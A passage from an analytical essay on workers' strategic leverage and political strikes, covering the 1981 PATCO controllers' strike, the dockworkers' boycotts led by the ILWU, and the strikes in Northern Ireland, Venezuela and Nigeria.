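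They handled most of the traffic because they worked much longer hours, including 12-hour shifts at first, and the FAA reduced the work to what they could manage. It closed about 60 small control towers and gave private planes a lower priority than airliners. It also ordered the 22 largest airports to halve their scheduled flights for at least a month. Butterworth and colleagues say this cut applied to peak hours. At O'Hare in Chicago, planes coming in to land had to stay 20 miles apart instead of five.

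Within four weeks, more than 45,000 people had applied to the FAA's training school. The course took 17 to 21 weeks, and the FAA planned to increase the number of graduates from about 1,500 to 5,500. But a new controller needed years of practice at a real airport to qualify fully. In July 1984, the FAA had 9,841 fully qualified controllers, compared with 13,133 before the strike. The recruits arrived far too late to defeat the walkout, which the government overcame with supervisors and a reduced timetable, but they later allowed it to replace the strikers permanently.

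### Applying the leverage model

To compare the strike's losses with the cost of the demands, the simple leverage model needs a figure for the daily damage. The editors' introduction to Reagan's *On the Air Traffic Controllers Strike* (1981) says he was warned that a strike could cost $150 million a day in lost domestic commerce. The table uses this figure for the damage with no controllers at work and assumes that the damage fell in proportion to the flights restored. The shares of flights come from Magnuson.

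| First week of August 1981 | Flights operating as scheduled | Implied loss that day |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 65 per cent | $53 million |
| Tuesday | 67 per cent | $50 million |
| Wednesday | 72 per cent | $42 million |
| Thursday | 83 per cent | $26 million |

By the FAA's estimate, the controllers' demands would have cost $641 million more than its June offer. If no one had filled in for the strikers, the strike would have done that much damage in little more than four days. At Thursday's rate, it would have taken 25 days. If the $641 million was a yearly cost, as seems likely, and the new contract had run for three years like the previous one, the strikers would have had to hold out for about 75 days without pay or a strike fund.

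These figures are very rough. Callahan (2021), in *40 Years On, Memories Linger of PATCO Strike That Grounded Labor*, says that the strike grounded about half of all flights on the first day, which is more than Magnuson's figures suggest. He also cites estimates that the airlines alone lost about $1 billion a month, or $33 million a day. The later figures of around 80 per cent may also overstate how well the FAA coped, because airlines that have cut their timetables can more easily fly every scheduled flight.

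The government didn't behave as though it was comparing these two sums. Training the replacements eventually cost $2 billion, according to Callahan, nearly three times the FAA's estimate for PATCO's whole package. One reason is that the airlines and their passengers bore most of the daily losses, but precedent probably mattered more. A *New York Times* editorial from that June, held by the Reagan Library (1981), called PATCO's terms an inflationary precedent for millions of federal employees. If two million of them had then won an extra $1,000 a year each, the annual cost would have been $2 billion. The postal workers, who had struck illegally in 1970, had a contract expiring soon after PATCO's.

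### Why nobody joined them

Supervisors filling in for the controllers could have done little if either the pilots or the mechanics had also refused to work, because there would have been nobody to fly the planes or nobody to service them. Labor Notes reports McCartin's view that the government could not have held out for long if both groups had joined the strike.

The pilots, however, wanted PATCO to lose. Earlier slowdowns had disrupted their flights, and many of them resented the controllers' claim that their job was equally demanding. The pilots' union monitored the safety of every flight during the strike, and its president said that the public could consider the skies safe as long as pilots kept flying. This deprived the strikers of their most frightening argument, that flying without them was dangerous. But Callahan says that confidential reports by the pilots' own safety committee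 expressed grave concerns about the replacement controllers.

William Winpisinger, the president of the machinists' union, marched with the strikers at O'Hare and demanded that Reagan negotiate, but his members kept servicing the jets. Magnuson notes that they did not cross the controllers' picket lines, because at most airports they could get to work without passing one. Winpisinger complained that the pilots, who might also lose jobs if airlines cut flights, ought to be more upset than his members, since pilots earned two and a half times as much.

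The head of the main union federation, the AFL-CIO, also joined the pickets but left each union to decide whether to help. Privately, union leaders were furious that Poli had called an unpopular strike with so little warning and without asking their advice. PATCO had also supported a presidential candidate most of them had opposed. Even without the legal limits on solidarity strikes, it is hard to see why a mechanic would have risked his job for the controllers. PATCO was not asking for anything on his behalf and had not promised to stay on strike for him, whereas Gdańsk's shipyard and transport workers had made each other that promise. Controllers in half a dozen other countries gave more practical help by delaying flights to and from the United States.

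The public was no more sympathetic. In a Gallup poll in mid-August, 59 per cent of Americans approved of the dismissals and 30 per cent disapproved. Even among union members, 49 per cent backed Reagan. Poli had made little effort to explain the dispute to Congress, and turned down a public relations firm's offer to help. Dennis Stout, a Cleveland controller whom the FAA fired after 13 years, wrote in a comment on UTA Libraries' *The 1981 PATCO Strike* (2021) that the strikers had severely underestimated how strongly the public opposed them.

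This support certainly made it easier for Reagan to refuse an amnesty. Smollett argues that it left him free to act as he chose, but he had decided on the dismissals before the strike began and carried them out before Gallup polled the public. A better campaign might not have helped the controllers much, because about seven in ten Americans thought that controllers should not be allowed to strike, and they felt the same about police officers and firefighters.

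### The case about safety

The controllers said they were striking for the passengers as well as for themselves. Their demands for a $10,000 raise and a bigger pension were plainly for their own benefit. Their demand for a shorter working week is harder to classify, because a tired controller can cause a collision.

PATCO had some good evidence on its side. A government task force warned in 1970 that the controllers' poor morale might endanger the public, blamed the FAA's managers for most of it and recommended much shorter hours. In 1979 the FAA ended a scheme that let controllers and pilots report their mistakes without punishment, and reports of mistakes dropped. The union had long asked the FAA to spread flights more evenly through the day. The FAA refused until the strike, when it spread them out to help the replacements cope, and Poli afterwards claimed this as a victory. Pels found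 that only seven of the union's demands concerned money, while 60 dealt with working conditions, from staffing levels to lighting and dress codes.

The evidence on stress was weaker. A five-year, $2.8 million study for the FAA found that controllers' work was not uniquely stressful. It traced many of their problems to autocratic managers, which a shorter week would not have fixed. Pels thinks the real issue was who controlled the workplace, and argues that money was not the main grievance because the controllers rejected a substantial pay rise in July. But they had asked for $10,000 and been offered less than half, so some may have rejected the offer because they wanted more money.

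A fairer test is whether the controllers would have given up pay to get more rest. Smollett says that the FAA was open to shorter hours if pay fell in proportion. That offer may never have been firm, since Magnuson reports that the government at first refused to discuss any shorter week. But he also reports that the controllers apparently would not accept a pay cut in return for one. Wanting both more rest and more money is not shameful, but it suggests that PATCO's claim was mainly sectional and that meeting it would have made flying somewhat safer as a side effect.

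### After the defeat

Labor Notes says that the government eventually gave the replacements much of what the strikers had wanted in pay and hours. That can't be right about hours in the first few years, because Pels reports that 48-hour weeks and compulsory overtime continued at many airports. In 1987 the new workforce voted to form its own union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), with much the same complaints as the strikers about overwork, old equipment and overbearing managers. Fired strikers could not return to the FAA until President Clinton lifted the ban in 1993, and by 2006 the agency had rehired only about 850 of them.

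The defeat probably hurt other unions as well. McCartin (2006) reports in *Remembering the day the strike died, 25 years ago* that the United States averaged more than 300 strikes of at least 1,000 workers a year between 1950 and 1980, and 46 a year between 1982 and 2000. By 2009 the number was no higher than five, according to Rhomberg's *The Return of Judicial Repression*. Private companies had long been legally allowed to replace strikers permanently, but most had been reluctant to do so. McCartin (2012) argues that Reagan showed them the public would accept permanent replacement, and that prominent employers rushed to copy him.

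It is hard to say how much of the fall in strikes was due to PATCO. McCartin also blames foreign competition and deregulation, and unions had been losing ground since the 1950s. Reagan was also not the first politician to replace strikers. In 1977 the mayor of Atlanta, a Democrat, replaced about 1,300 striking refuse workers after a 48-hour ultimatum like Reagan's. The best evidence of direct imitation comes from Donald Devine, who ran the government's personnel office and said company executives had told him they were following the government's example. Devine had an obvious interest in claiming credit, but Wisconsin's governor Scott Walker also cited the dismissals as his inspiration when he cut back public employees' union rights in 2011.

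Olson's arithmetic applies here too. The strikers made up about one in a thousand of the 15 million members of AFL-CIO unions. They would have kept nearly all the gains from a victory, but most of the damage their defeat did to the right to strike fell on people they had never consulted.

### Absences during the shutdowns

Controllers have since disrupted air traffic twice without calling a strike. When Congress fails to pass a budget, parts of the federal government shut down. Controllers have to keep working but are not paid until the government reopens.

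The shutdown of 2018–19 began in December because President Trump wanted $5.7 billion for a wall on the Mexican border and the Democrats refused. On 25 January, the day controllers missed their second pay cheque, several stayed away from control centres in Virginia and Florida. CNN later put the number at ten. The FAA briefly stopped flights into LaGuardia airport in New York, and delays spread along the east coast. That afternoon, Trump agreed to reopen the government for three weeks without money for the wall.

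The shutdown of 2025 lasted 43 days, from 1 October to 12 November. This time Senate Democrats were holding out for an extension of health-insurance subsidies, and about 13,000 controllers were working unpaid. On 31 October, the FAA reported that nearly 80 per cent of controllers were absent at its facilities around New York. A week later the government ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 major airports by an initial 4 per cent. Airlines cancelled more than 2,000 flights on Sunday 9 November. That evening, eight members of the Democratic caucus voted with the Republicans to advance a deal that promised a later vote on the subsidies but did not extend them.

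The timing suggests that the absences added to the pressure for a settlement, but there were other pressures. By January 2019, about 800,000 federal employees had gone a month without pay and some Republican senators had lost patience. In November 2025, millions of people faced delays in food aid. The flight cuts that month were partly the government's choice, since officials decided how many flights the remaining staff could safely handle.

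The controllers' motives are even less clear. Some had taken second jobs or could not pay for childcare, and others were exhausted or ill. NATCA denied organising any absences, but it would have had to deny it either way, because organising them would have been illegal and everyone in the union knew what had happened to PATCO. After the 2025 shutdown, the government gave $10,000 bonuses to the 776 controllers and technicians who had not missed any work. Most of the others may not have been protesting, since many people take a day off over six weeks.

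An absence like this does not count as using leverage for a cause, even if it helps to end a shutdown, because these controllers made no demand that anyone could accept or refuse. The absences also added to the pressure on opposite sides, on Trump in 2019 and on the Democrats in 2025. A controller who stayed at home in the hope of reopening the government was using her position for a purpose, but nobody else could tell whether she was doing that or was ill. If the absentees shared any demand, it was probably to be paid.

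Ten controllers' absences in 2019 may have done more to change a president's mind than 13,000 strikers did in 1981. In 2019 the FAA had no spare supervisors to take over, and Trump could end the disruption by settling with Congress, whereas Reagan would have had to give in to the controllers themselves.

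## Dockworkers' unions that act for people outside them

To help people on other continents, dockworkers on the American west coast have repeatedly refused to handle cargo. The American air traffic controllers, by contrast, asked for little on anyone else's behalf in 1981, and hardly anyone helped them. Cole (2013), in *No Justice, No Ships Get Loaded*, dates the dockworkers' first refusal to 1935, when those in San Francisco refused to load metal for Italy's war in Ethiopia. They later refused scrap iron bound for Japan and military supplies for Chile's dictator, Augusto Pinochet. East-coast dockworkers do the same job and could stop just as much trade, but they have seldom refused cargo for such reasons.

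*In the Interest of Others* (2013), by the political scientists John Ahlquist and Margaret Levi, compares four transport unions to try to explain why some take up outside causes and others don't. The International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), which represents the west-coast dockworkers, and Australia's Waterside Workers' Federation both did so for decades. The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), on the east and Gulf coasts, and the Teamsters, best known for organising lorry drivers, discouraged political causes unrelated to their members' economic interests. All four held strategic positions, so position alone cannot explain the difference.

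### What successful leaders can ask for

In Ahlquist and Levi's account, a union's founders must first win better pay and conditions, because that is why most people join. Leaders who do this well are hard to replace, so members will accept some demands from them to keep them. Ahlquist and Levi call what these leaders can demand a "leadership rent".

An invented example shows how large the rent could be. Suppose the current leaders have won $45 an hour and their likeliest replacements would have won only $40. A docker who works 2,000 hours a year earns $10,000 more a year under the current leaders. If they asked him to give up shifts worth $360 each for a cause he cared nothing about, he would still be better off keeping them unless they asked for more than about 27 shifts a year.

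Leaders can take the rent as money or as political support. Cole (2014) explains in his review of the book that leaders of the Teamsters and the ILA took it as high salaries or as members' tolerance of corruption. The leaders of the ILWU and the Australian federation, many of them communists, asked members to support their political aims.

A docker whose leader asks him to lose wages for Indonesian rebels may reasonably wonder who benefits, but the union's rules can reassure him. OnLabor's *How Unions Can Expand Their Members' Community of Fate* lists the main safeguards as limits on leaders' pay, members' power to remove leaders, and enough information for members to judge what they are voting on. Ahlquist and Levi call the result contingent consent, meaning that members go along with political action as long as the union keeps delivering the benefits it promised, its leaders remain accountable,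 and enough other members take part.

Some members then start to care about the causes themselves. A retired Australian docker told Ahlquist and Levi about a lunchtime meeting in the 1940s where he learned that Dutch ships were coming to Sydney to load arms to use against Indonesia's independence movement. He had never heard of the rebellion and disliked his leaders' communism, but he was shocked and joined the boycott. Ahlquist and Levi would say that his community of fate, the people whose welfare he saw as tied to his own, had grown to include Indonesians.

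The ILWU's early history fits the theory well. *On (And Off) the Waterfront* (Meyris, 2024), a review of three books about the union, describes how San Francisco's dockworkers waited on the pavement each morning hoping for a job. Employers could easily pass over anyone who had complained. A coast-wide strike in 1934 led to a hiring hall, where union representatives assigned the work and shared out the hours. Harry Bridges, the Australian-born docker who led the strike, was later the union's president for more than thirty years.

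Members seem to have kept Bridges as leader more because of the hiring hall than because of his opinions. Early in the Cold War, he asked them to support the left-wing presidential candidate Henry Wallace and to oppose the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe. Even in Local 10, the San Francisco branch and the most militant in the union, only 52 per cent voted for Wallace and only 55 per cent voted against the plan.

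### The South African cargo

Local 10's best-known boycott began in October 1984, when about 400 members watched *Last Grave at Dimbaza*, a documentary about apartheid shot secretly in South Africa. Howard Keylor, a white left-winger, proposed boycotting the next ship that arrived with South African cargo. Leo Robinson, a black docker who had campaigned against apartheid since the Soweto uprising of 1976, amended the motion so that members would unload everything else on board. FoundSF's *Bay Area Longshore Workers Fought Against Apartheid* says the vote was unanimous. The left-wing newsletter *Militant Longshoreman* (1984) says the branch's executive board had already unanimously backed a boycott.

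The *Nedlloyd Kimberley* docked on 24 November. A union dispatcher who knew about the plan assigned supporters to the ship, and a sympathetic clerk told them which cargo was South African. The dockworkers unloaded the rest and left steel, car parts and wine in the hold. Hundreds of people demonstrated at the pier every day. The employers looked for another west-coast port that would take the ship, but Bay Crossings reports that none would. Dockworkers unloaded the cargo on the eleventh day, when the branch and individual members faced a federal injunction and fines. A later issue of *Militant Longshoreman* criticized the officers for giving in and ordering members to work. It also reported that the fines and damages had so far been suspended.

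The members took a real risk by openly breaking their contract. In an earlier boycott, in 1977, they could say they were refusing to cross a picket line for their own safety. But this boycott probably cost them little in wages, since they refused only part of one ship's cargo. It did little direct economic damage to South Africa, but it made the national news, and *Rank and file longshore leader honored at memorial*, in People's World, credits it with starting a wider movement along the coast.

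Black South Africans had no vote in their own country, so they could not authorise the boycott through one. The nearest thing to their approval came after an earlier boycott. In 1962, Local 10 members refused to work a ship carrying South African goods, and the acting head of a persecuted federation of black South African unions wrote to thank them.

### Did the leaders lead?

Cole, a historian who interviewed many of the activists, thinks Ahlquist and Levi give the leaders too much credit. Robinson was an ordinary member when he wrote the resolution that created Local 10's southern Africa committee, and the committee spent eight years educating other dockworkers before the 1984 vote. During the boycott, union officials privately agreed with the employers that it broke the contract, and the union's monthly paper printed almost nothing about it. On May Day 2008, the ILWU stopped work along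 the entire coast for one shift to protest the war in Iraq. That idea also came from activists in Local 10, who won over a coast-wide meeting of delegates and then persuaded wavering branches.

Cole is convincing about where these actions started, and they are hard to describe as something leaders demanded in return for good contracts. But his evidence supports the part of the theory about rules. Robinson and Keylor could put a motion to a members' meeting and win because the union's founders had built a democratic organisation. Cole accepts that there is a strong case for crediting Bridges with creating the conditions for later activism.

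The theory has more difficulty explaining dockworkers in Durban, South Africa. In 1935 they refused to load meat for the Italian army in Ethiopia, although they had neither a recognised union nor leaders who had won them good wages. Police broke their picket line, and loading resumed. In 2008, when they had a legal union, they refused to unload Chinese weapons, including three million rounds of ammunition, bound for Robert Mugabe's government in Zimbabwe. Workers in other southern African ports did the same, and the ship took its cargo back to China. Political conviction was evidently enough to start the 1935 boycott, but the organised dockworkers of 2008 had a much better chance of succeeding.

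The outside causes that dockworkers took up were not always left-wing. During the Cold War, dockworkers in New York protested against Soviet ships. Unionised dockworkers there could evidently act on foreign policy when they cared about the issue, so they differed from the ILWU's members partly in which causes appealed to them.

Members may also gain from these actions, in which case they are not taking part as a favour to their leaders. Ahlquist and Levi think a political stoppage can show employers that the union is strong at less cost than a long strike over pay. They found that the timing of the ILWU's political strikes had little to do with its contract negotiations before a long strike in 1971–72, but was closely linked to them afterwards. That strike had ended in a draw at best, so the union may have needed to look strong again. Another explanation is that most American unions agree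 not to strike until their contract expires.

If political stoppages strengthen a union, the union can help outsiders without being especially altruistic. But it would then help them mainly when it had its own reasons to show strength, which may not be when they need help.

### Persuaded or selected?

When a union's members support outside causes, the union may have changed their minds or attracted people who already held those views. To find out which, Ahlquist and Levi studied members' opinions on foreign trade. West-coast dockworkers have gained more from trade than almost any other manual workers in America, because more imports mean more ships to unload. Yet their union, the ILWU, opposes trade liberalisation, largely out of solidarity with workers who lose their jobs when factories move abroad.

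In *Provoking Preferences*, Ahlquist, Clayton and Levi (2014) surveyed people who worked under the union and compared them with otherwise similar people outside it. In their book, Ahlquist and Levi also compared full members with casual workers, who do dock work but are not yet full members, and recent members with long-standing members of the same age. If the job itself shaped people's opinions, casual workers should hold much the same opinions as full members. Ahlquist and colleagues concluded that membership affects what people think about trade, and that standard economic theories, in which people support whatever raises their income, could not easily explain the results.

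These comparisons can't fully rule out selection. People who disliked the union's politics may have been more likely to leave, and casuals who agreed with them may have been keener to stay. Kim and Margalit (2017), in *Informed Preferences*, separated the explanations better by using differences in whether the law lets workers opt out of a union, and by following a union that reversed its position on trade. The reversal changed the union's message while its membership stayed much the same. According to PoliSciData's *Union Influence Contrasted With Self-Selection Effects on Trade Preferences*, selection explained only about a quarter of the effect.

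Unions therefore seem to persuade their members, at least about trade. But telling a pollster that you oppose a trade agreement requires no sacrifice, and a docker who agrees with the union on tariffs may still not give up a day's pay for someone in Soweto. In *Can U.S. Unions Learn to Mobilize Workers in New Ways?*, Ahlquist and Levi say that campaigns change the beliefs of only some members, and they advise leaders to respect those who still disagree. Restricting imports also raises prices for everyone who buys them, so the ILWU's position on trade, though broad, is not clearly in the public interest.

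Selection probably mattered more among the organisers. Among the leading anti-apartheid activists in Local 10, Larry Wright had communist parents and had worked for African liberation at university, and Bill Proctor's stepfather was a well-known communist in the branch. Robinson, however, had only a vague idea of South Africa before 1976. A few committed people seem to have spent years persuading a much larger number.

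### The Gaza pickets

In 2014 and 2021, activists opposed to Israel's attacks on Gaza tried to stop ships of the Israeli line Zim from unloading at American ports. American law bans political strikes, so the activists used community picket lines. Fox-Hodess and Ziadah (2025), in *Community picket lines and social movement unionism on the U.S. docks, 2014–2021*, explain how these work on the west coast. Protesters gather at the terminal gates, and the union calls an arbitrator. If the arbitrator decides that crossing the line would be unsafe, the dockworkers stay out and receive stand-by pay. Otherwise, dockworkers who still refuse to cross lose that pay, but the employer cannot punish them for refusing in good faith. Those who get their jobs through the hiring hall can also decline work on any given day.

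Fox-Hodess and Ziadah interviewed 16 organisers and union members about four ports. The results in 2021 varied widely.

| Port | Dockworkers' union | Protesters | What happened to the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | ILWU Local 10, left-leaning | Several thousand | Left without unloading |
| Seattle | ILWU Local 19, divided between left and right | About 250, later about 100 | Unloaded after nearly two weeks at sea and six more days in port |
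| Long Beach | ILWU Local 13, moderate | About 200 | Docked after several hours' delay |
| Port Elizabeth, near New York | ILA | 100 to 150 | Two ships unloaded as normal |

The three ILWU branches had the same founders and national union but behaved very differently, so the founding generation cannot fully explain their behavior. Activists in Oakland had visited the hiring hall during both daily shifts for three weeks before the 2014 picket. They compared Israel's treatment of Palestinians with police racism in America, which mattered to many members of the mostly black branch. In Seattle, some dockworkers first heard about the issue when they found protesters between them and their jobs.

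The comparison is weaker evidence about the ILA. Port Elizabeth is far from New York's activists, its terminal stands on a private road, and police confined the protest to a pen. Most of the dockworkers were already inside when the protesters reached the gate. They never had to choose whether to cross a picket line, so this case doesn't show what they would have done.

Even in Oakland, the pickets cost casual workers a day's pay in August 2014, because the dockworkers' contract had expired and the union could not call an arbitrator. Some union leaders worried that the protest would distract from negotiations over a new contract. Zim then withdrew all its business from the west coast until 2021. A port is easier to replace than a country's whole oil industry. One Local 10 activist warned that members become less willing to act when shipping companies take their business elsewhere, and urged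 the organisers to picket other ports too.

In 2025, Italian dockworkers protested alongside many other workers. On 22 September, they blocked ports including Genoa and Livorno during a general strike over Gaza, which railway workers and teachers also joined. A second general strike followed on 3 October, after Israel intercepted an aid flotilla.

### What the same unions did about machines

In 1960 the ILWU had to decide how to respond to machines that would replace many of its members. Shipping companies wanted to pack cargo into standard metal containers, which a crane can lift straight onto a lorry or train. This took far less labour. In 1954, the port of New York used 35,000 workers to move 13.2 million tons of cargo. In 1995, 3,700 workers moved 44.9 million tons, about 32 times as much per worker.

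In the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement, Bridges chose to give the union's consent to the employers' new methods in return for a $29 million fund. The fund protected members against layoffs, guaranteed them a minimum income, and paid for pensions and early retirement. Few American unions, if any, had won so much for workers whose jobs were about to disappear.

The agreement still served the union's own members rather than workers in general. Older members, who already had the best pay and hours, gained most from the retirement payments. Men trained on the new equipment became "steady men", who worked more hours than the rest, which undermined the old principle of sharing work equally. The main losers were people who would have become dockworkers in the following decades, and they had no say. The union could have asked employers to preserve more of these future jobs, but then it would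 have had less to offer in exchange for its members' security.

Historians disagree about whether Bridges could have done better. Meyris reports that Cole sympathises with the left-wing members who wanted to strike for stronger job protection. Robert Cherny, Bridges's biographer, doubts that a strike would have worked, because the employers had probably dismissed their own chief negotiator in 1966 for giving away too much. The strike of 1971–72 supports Cherny's view. It won higher wages, higher pensions and a guarantee of work or pay for 26 weeks, but the union might have got much the same without it.

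The ILA took a harder line on automation in its own dispute. On 1 October 2024, about 45,000 of its members closed ports from Maine to Texas, the union's first strike along the whole coast since 1977. President Biden had said he would not use federal law to order them back. The strikers returned to work three days later, after the employers agreed to raise pay by about 62 per cent over six years. The two sides settled the argument over automation in January 2025 with a contract that kept a ban on fully automated terminals and guaranteed jobs alongside some new equipment. Members approved it the next month with nearly 99 per cent of the vote.

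The demands plainly served the union's own members, but the limits on automation may also help future dockworkers by keeping jobs open for them. The cost falls on companies that ship goods and eventually on their customers. The ILWU's agreement did roughly the reverse, making shipping cheaper and leaving fewer jobs for the next generation. On this issue, the ILWU was no more generous to future dockworkers than its rival, despite its wider community of fate.

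The ILWU's bargain did, however, preserve the hiring hall, which later allowed Oakland's dockworkers to turn away the Zim ships.

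## Political strikes that served one side or failed

Power-station workers in Northern Ireland in 1974, oil workers in Nigeria in 1994 and oil staff in Venezuela in 2002–03 tried to bring down a government, unlike the Oakland dockworkers who turned away ships. All three groups made broad demands, but the Northern Irish strike served one community at the expense of another, and the other two failed.

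### Power cuts in Northern Ireland, 1974

One party had governed Northern Ireland for fifty years. It represented unionists, mostly Protestants who wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, and excluded nationalists, mostly Catholics who wanted a united Ireland. In 1972, during the violent conflict known as the Troubles, the British government abolished the local parliament and planned for the two communities to share power. In June 1973, voters elected an Assembly with 52 members in favour of the plan and 26 against, according to History Ireland's *Sunningdale and the 1974 Ulster Workers' Council strike*.

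A power-sharing Executive took office in Northern Ireland in January 1974. Its parties had also agreed, at Sunningdale in England, to a Council of Ireland, in which the northern and southern governments would deal with shared concerns. Many unionists feared the Council would lead to a united Ireland. The British government had kept opponents of power-sharing out of the talks.

The Ulster Workers' Council (UWC), which called the strike, was tiny. *Fourteen May Days* (Anderson, 1994) describes about a dozen people at its meeting on the Saturday before the strike, including two elderly men who represented nobody. But one of its leaders, Billy Kelly, was a power worker with supporters in the generating stations. The Spectator (1974) explained that under the old parliament only loyal Protestants had got jobs there. Protestants therefore already held these key jobs when the dispute began.

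In a press statement, the Ulster Workers Council (1974) said that the power workers were willing to supply homes, hospitals and farms, but that managers had not accepted the offer. The offer was never realistic, because the strikers planned to cut output to 400 megawatts, which would have been too little even with every factory closed. A unionist politician who had talked to the organisers told the Assembly that Northern Ireland was using 725 megawatts, and that homes, farms, hospitals and drainage took about two-thirds of it, or roughly 480. By 20 May, output was down to about a third of normal, according to Melaugh in *Ulster Workers' Council Strike*.

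Outside the power stations, the UWC had few supporters and relied on Protestant paramilitaries to empty the factories. The strike date was set at a meeting at the headquarters of the largest group, the Ulster Defence Association (UDA), which had about 6,000 members. Anderson says the UWC did not make the decision.

On the first morning, 15 May, most people went to work. At the Harland and Wolff shipyard, the largest employer in Northern Ireland, organisers asked workers at a lunchtime meeting whether they opposed the Sunningdale agreement. The mainly Protestant crowd said they did, and the organisers told them they were on strike. The Irish News reports that 3,000 men voted to support the strike, but by Anderson's account nobody had asked them about striking. Rumours then spread that cars left in the yard would be burned. At an engineering works, a UWC organiser walked between the machines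 in sunglasses, shaking his fist, and many workers soon left.

The UDA's leader, Andy Tyrie, had told his officers to avoid violence, but the UDA did not count intimidation as violence. Its men blocked roads, and in the port of Larne men with clubs kept shops shut. Larne controlled the approach to the biggest power station, so the paramilitaries could reduce the electricity supply without the power workers' help. The Anarchist Library's *When British army chiefs refused to obey orders*, which is hostile to both the strikers and the authorities, puts the number of intimidation reports in one police division at 709, of which the police cleared up two.

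The strike severely harmed bystanders. Farmers dumped milk, postal deliveries stopped and the sewerage system began to deteriorate. One night, a gang wrecked pubs that had stayed open in Ballymena, and gunmen shot dead a Catholic publican and his brother just outside the town. Merlyn Rees, the British minister for Northern Ireland, told Parliament that the strike had cost £225 million (Hansard, 1974). That was nearly two-thirds of what Britain expected to transfer to Northern Ireland that year, excluding loans.

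### The February election

The strikers' best argument was the result of the British general election of 28 February 1974. Opponents of Sunningdale won 11 of Northern Ireland's 12 seats and 51 per cent of the vote, while unionists who supported it won 13 per cent. Rees himself called the result a severe blow to the Executive's authority, and Melaugh describes the election as effectively a referendum on power-sharing and the Council of Ireland. The UWC said that the government was ignoring "the will of the majority". In the Commons debate of 20 May, a unionist MP argued that ministers could accept the election result without giving in to the strike.

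This mandate was real but limited, since almost half the voters had supported somebody else. The Assembly had its own mandate from 1973, and on the eve of the strike it rejected a motion against Sunningdale by 44 votes to 28. More importantly, power-sharing existed to stop the majority from governing alone. A majority vote could show that most people disliked the arrangement, but not that ending it would serve the whole population. The UWC's demand for new Assembly elections was easier to defend, since it would at least have given nationalists a vote on what came next.

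Intimidation got the strike started, but public support seems to have grown as it went on, and anger probably did as much as intimidation to keep it going. Only about 200 people joined a march back to work on 21 May, led by the head of Britain's trade union federation. Four days later, the prime minister, Harold Wilson, accused the strikers of "sponging on Westminster and British democracy" (Wilson (1974), in *Text of broadcast made by Harold Wilson on 25 May 1974*). Many Protestants took this as an insult to all of them, and some wore small sponges in their lapels. The shipyard's chief shop steward, who had strongly opposed the strike, changed his mind.

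The army could not run the power stations alone, and the managers would not help. Rees refused to negotiate, the Executive's unionist members resigned on 28 May, and the Executive collapsed. The UWC called off the strike the next day without getting new elections. Britain resumed governing Northern Ireland directly, so the strikers had removed nationalists from office but had not put themselves or their allies in charge.

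### The Venezuelan oil stoppage, 2002–03

Managers were on the strikers' side in Venezuela too, but the strikers lost. On 2 December 2002, most of the senior managers and many of the staff at the state oil company, PDVSA, joined a general strike to force out President Hugo Chávez. Much of the business community backed the strike, and the government called it a lockout, according to the business news service BNamericas.

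Before the stoppage, Venezuela produced about 3.2 million barrels of oil a day. Reports of the lowest daily output during it range from 25,000 barrels (Inter Press Service) to 200,000 (Petroleum News). Dismissed PDVSA officials gave 340,000 in Oil & Gas Journal's *PDVSA workers oppose takeover of PDVSA by Chávez*, possibly for a later date. Even at 340,000, output had fallen by almost 90 per cent. Inter Press Service estimates that the stoppage cost the country about $10 billion, or a tenth of a year's national income. Most of this loss fell on people who had no say in the stoppage. Haver Analytics' *Venezuela Struggles to Recover from Early 2003 Oil Strike* (2003) reports that in the third quarter of 2003 the economy was still more than 7 per cent smaller than a year earlier.

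Chávez accepted these losses and replaced the strikers. PDVSA dismissed about 18,000 of its 39,000 employees, though some reports give figures from 12,000 to 20,000. It brought back retired workers, and output recovered faster than many analysts had expected, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Venezuela's oil strike may be over, but industry faces high hurdles*. The International Energy Agency estimated that Venezuela was pumping 1.2 million barrels a day by early February, twice as much as in January (Southeast Missourian, 2003). By March, even the strikers acknowledged that output had reached about 2 million (Los Angeles Times, 2003).

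Chávez could replace strikers more easily than the Shah could, because he still had some 21,000 employees whom he had not dismissed. The energy minister accused the strikers of wrecking equipment, but José Toro Hardy, a former PDVSA executive, said that they had handed over undamaged installations, which untrained replacements then damaged while trying to restart them.

Each side said it was defending democracy. Juan Fernández, who led the dismissed staff's organisation, turned down an offer to rehire them and said that "freedom cannot be negotiated", according to *Current situation of employees of the state oil company Petróleos de Venezuela*, a briefing for Canada's refugee board. Chávez's supporters could answer that he had won presidential elections in 1998 and 2000. Many of the strikers had also joined an April 2002 strike that helped trigger a brief coup against him.

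The strikers could reasonably claim a right to strike. Venezuelan law did not allow strikes over the government's social or economic policy, but the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, found that the strikers had engaged in legitimate strike activity (Human Rights Watch's *V. Organized Labor*). But the right to strike did not give them a mandate to remove a president, and they had the support of huge demonstrations rather than an election result.

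The constitution allowed voters to recall a president once he had served half his term, which for Chávez meant from August 2003. His opponents had tried to hold an advisory referendum sooner, but the supreme court blocked it in January 2003, which gave them some reason to doubt that they could use official procedures to remove him. They eventually got a recall vote in August 2004, and about 59 per cent of voters chose to keep him. The opposition alleged fraud, but international observers accepted the result.

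The briefing for the refugee board reports that PDVSA froze the strikers' pensions and that the National Guard used tear gas and rubber bullets to evict families from company houses. Chávez gained full control of PDVSA, which supplied most of the country's foreign currency. The strikers' fears about democracy look better founded now than they did in 2004, because elections stopped being fair under his successor, Nicolás Maduro. But the failed strike removed thousands of Chávez's opponents from the oil industry, which made both men harder to resist.

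### Nigeria's annulled election, 1994

Nigeria's oil unions could cite a national election in support of their choice for president, the businessman Moshood Abiola. Early results put him ahead in the June 1993 vote, which was meant to end military rule, but the military government annulled it without releasing the full results. General Sani Abacha seized power that November, and in June 1994 his government arrested Abiola for declaring himself president.

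NUPENG, the blue-collar oil union, had about 150,000 members, according to The Independent. It went on strike on 4 July, and PENGASSAN, the union for senior staff, joined it a week or two later. *Nigeria* (Isaac, 1995) quotes the unions' written demand that the government restore "all democratic structures" and install the winner of the election. The unions also complained about conditions in their own industry, but their main demand was broad. In theory, they were in a strong position, because oil earned about 96 per cent of Nigeria's foreign currency.

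The strike hurt the public before it hurt the generals. Iran's oil workers had tried to cut exports while keeping homes supplied. Human Rights Watch (1995) reports that the Nigerian strike immediately disrupted domestic fuel supplies and set off riots, but did not affect exports at first. Refineries closed and people had no fuel for cooking or lighting, yet crude production fell by only 20 per cent. Export earnings had dropped seriously by August, after a month of shortages at home. A Nigerian civil liberties group accused Mobil of replacing strikers with foreign workers, which the company denied.

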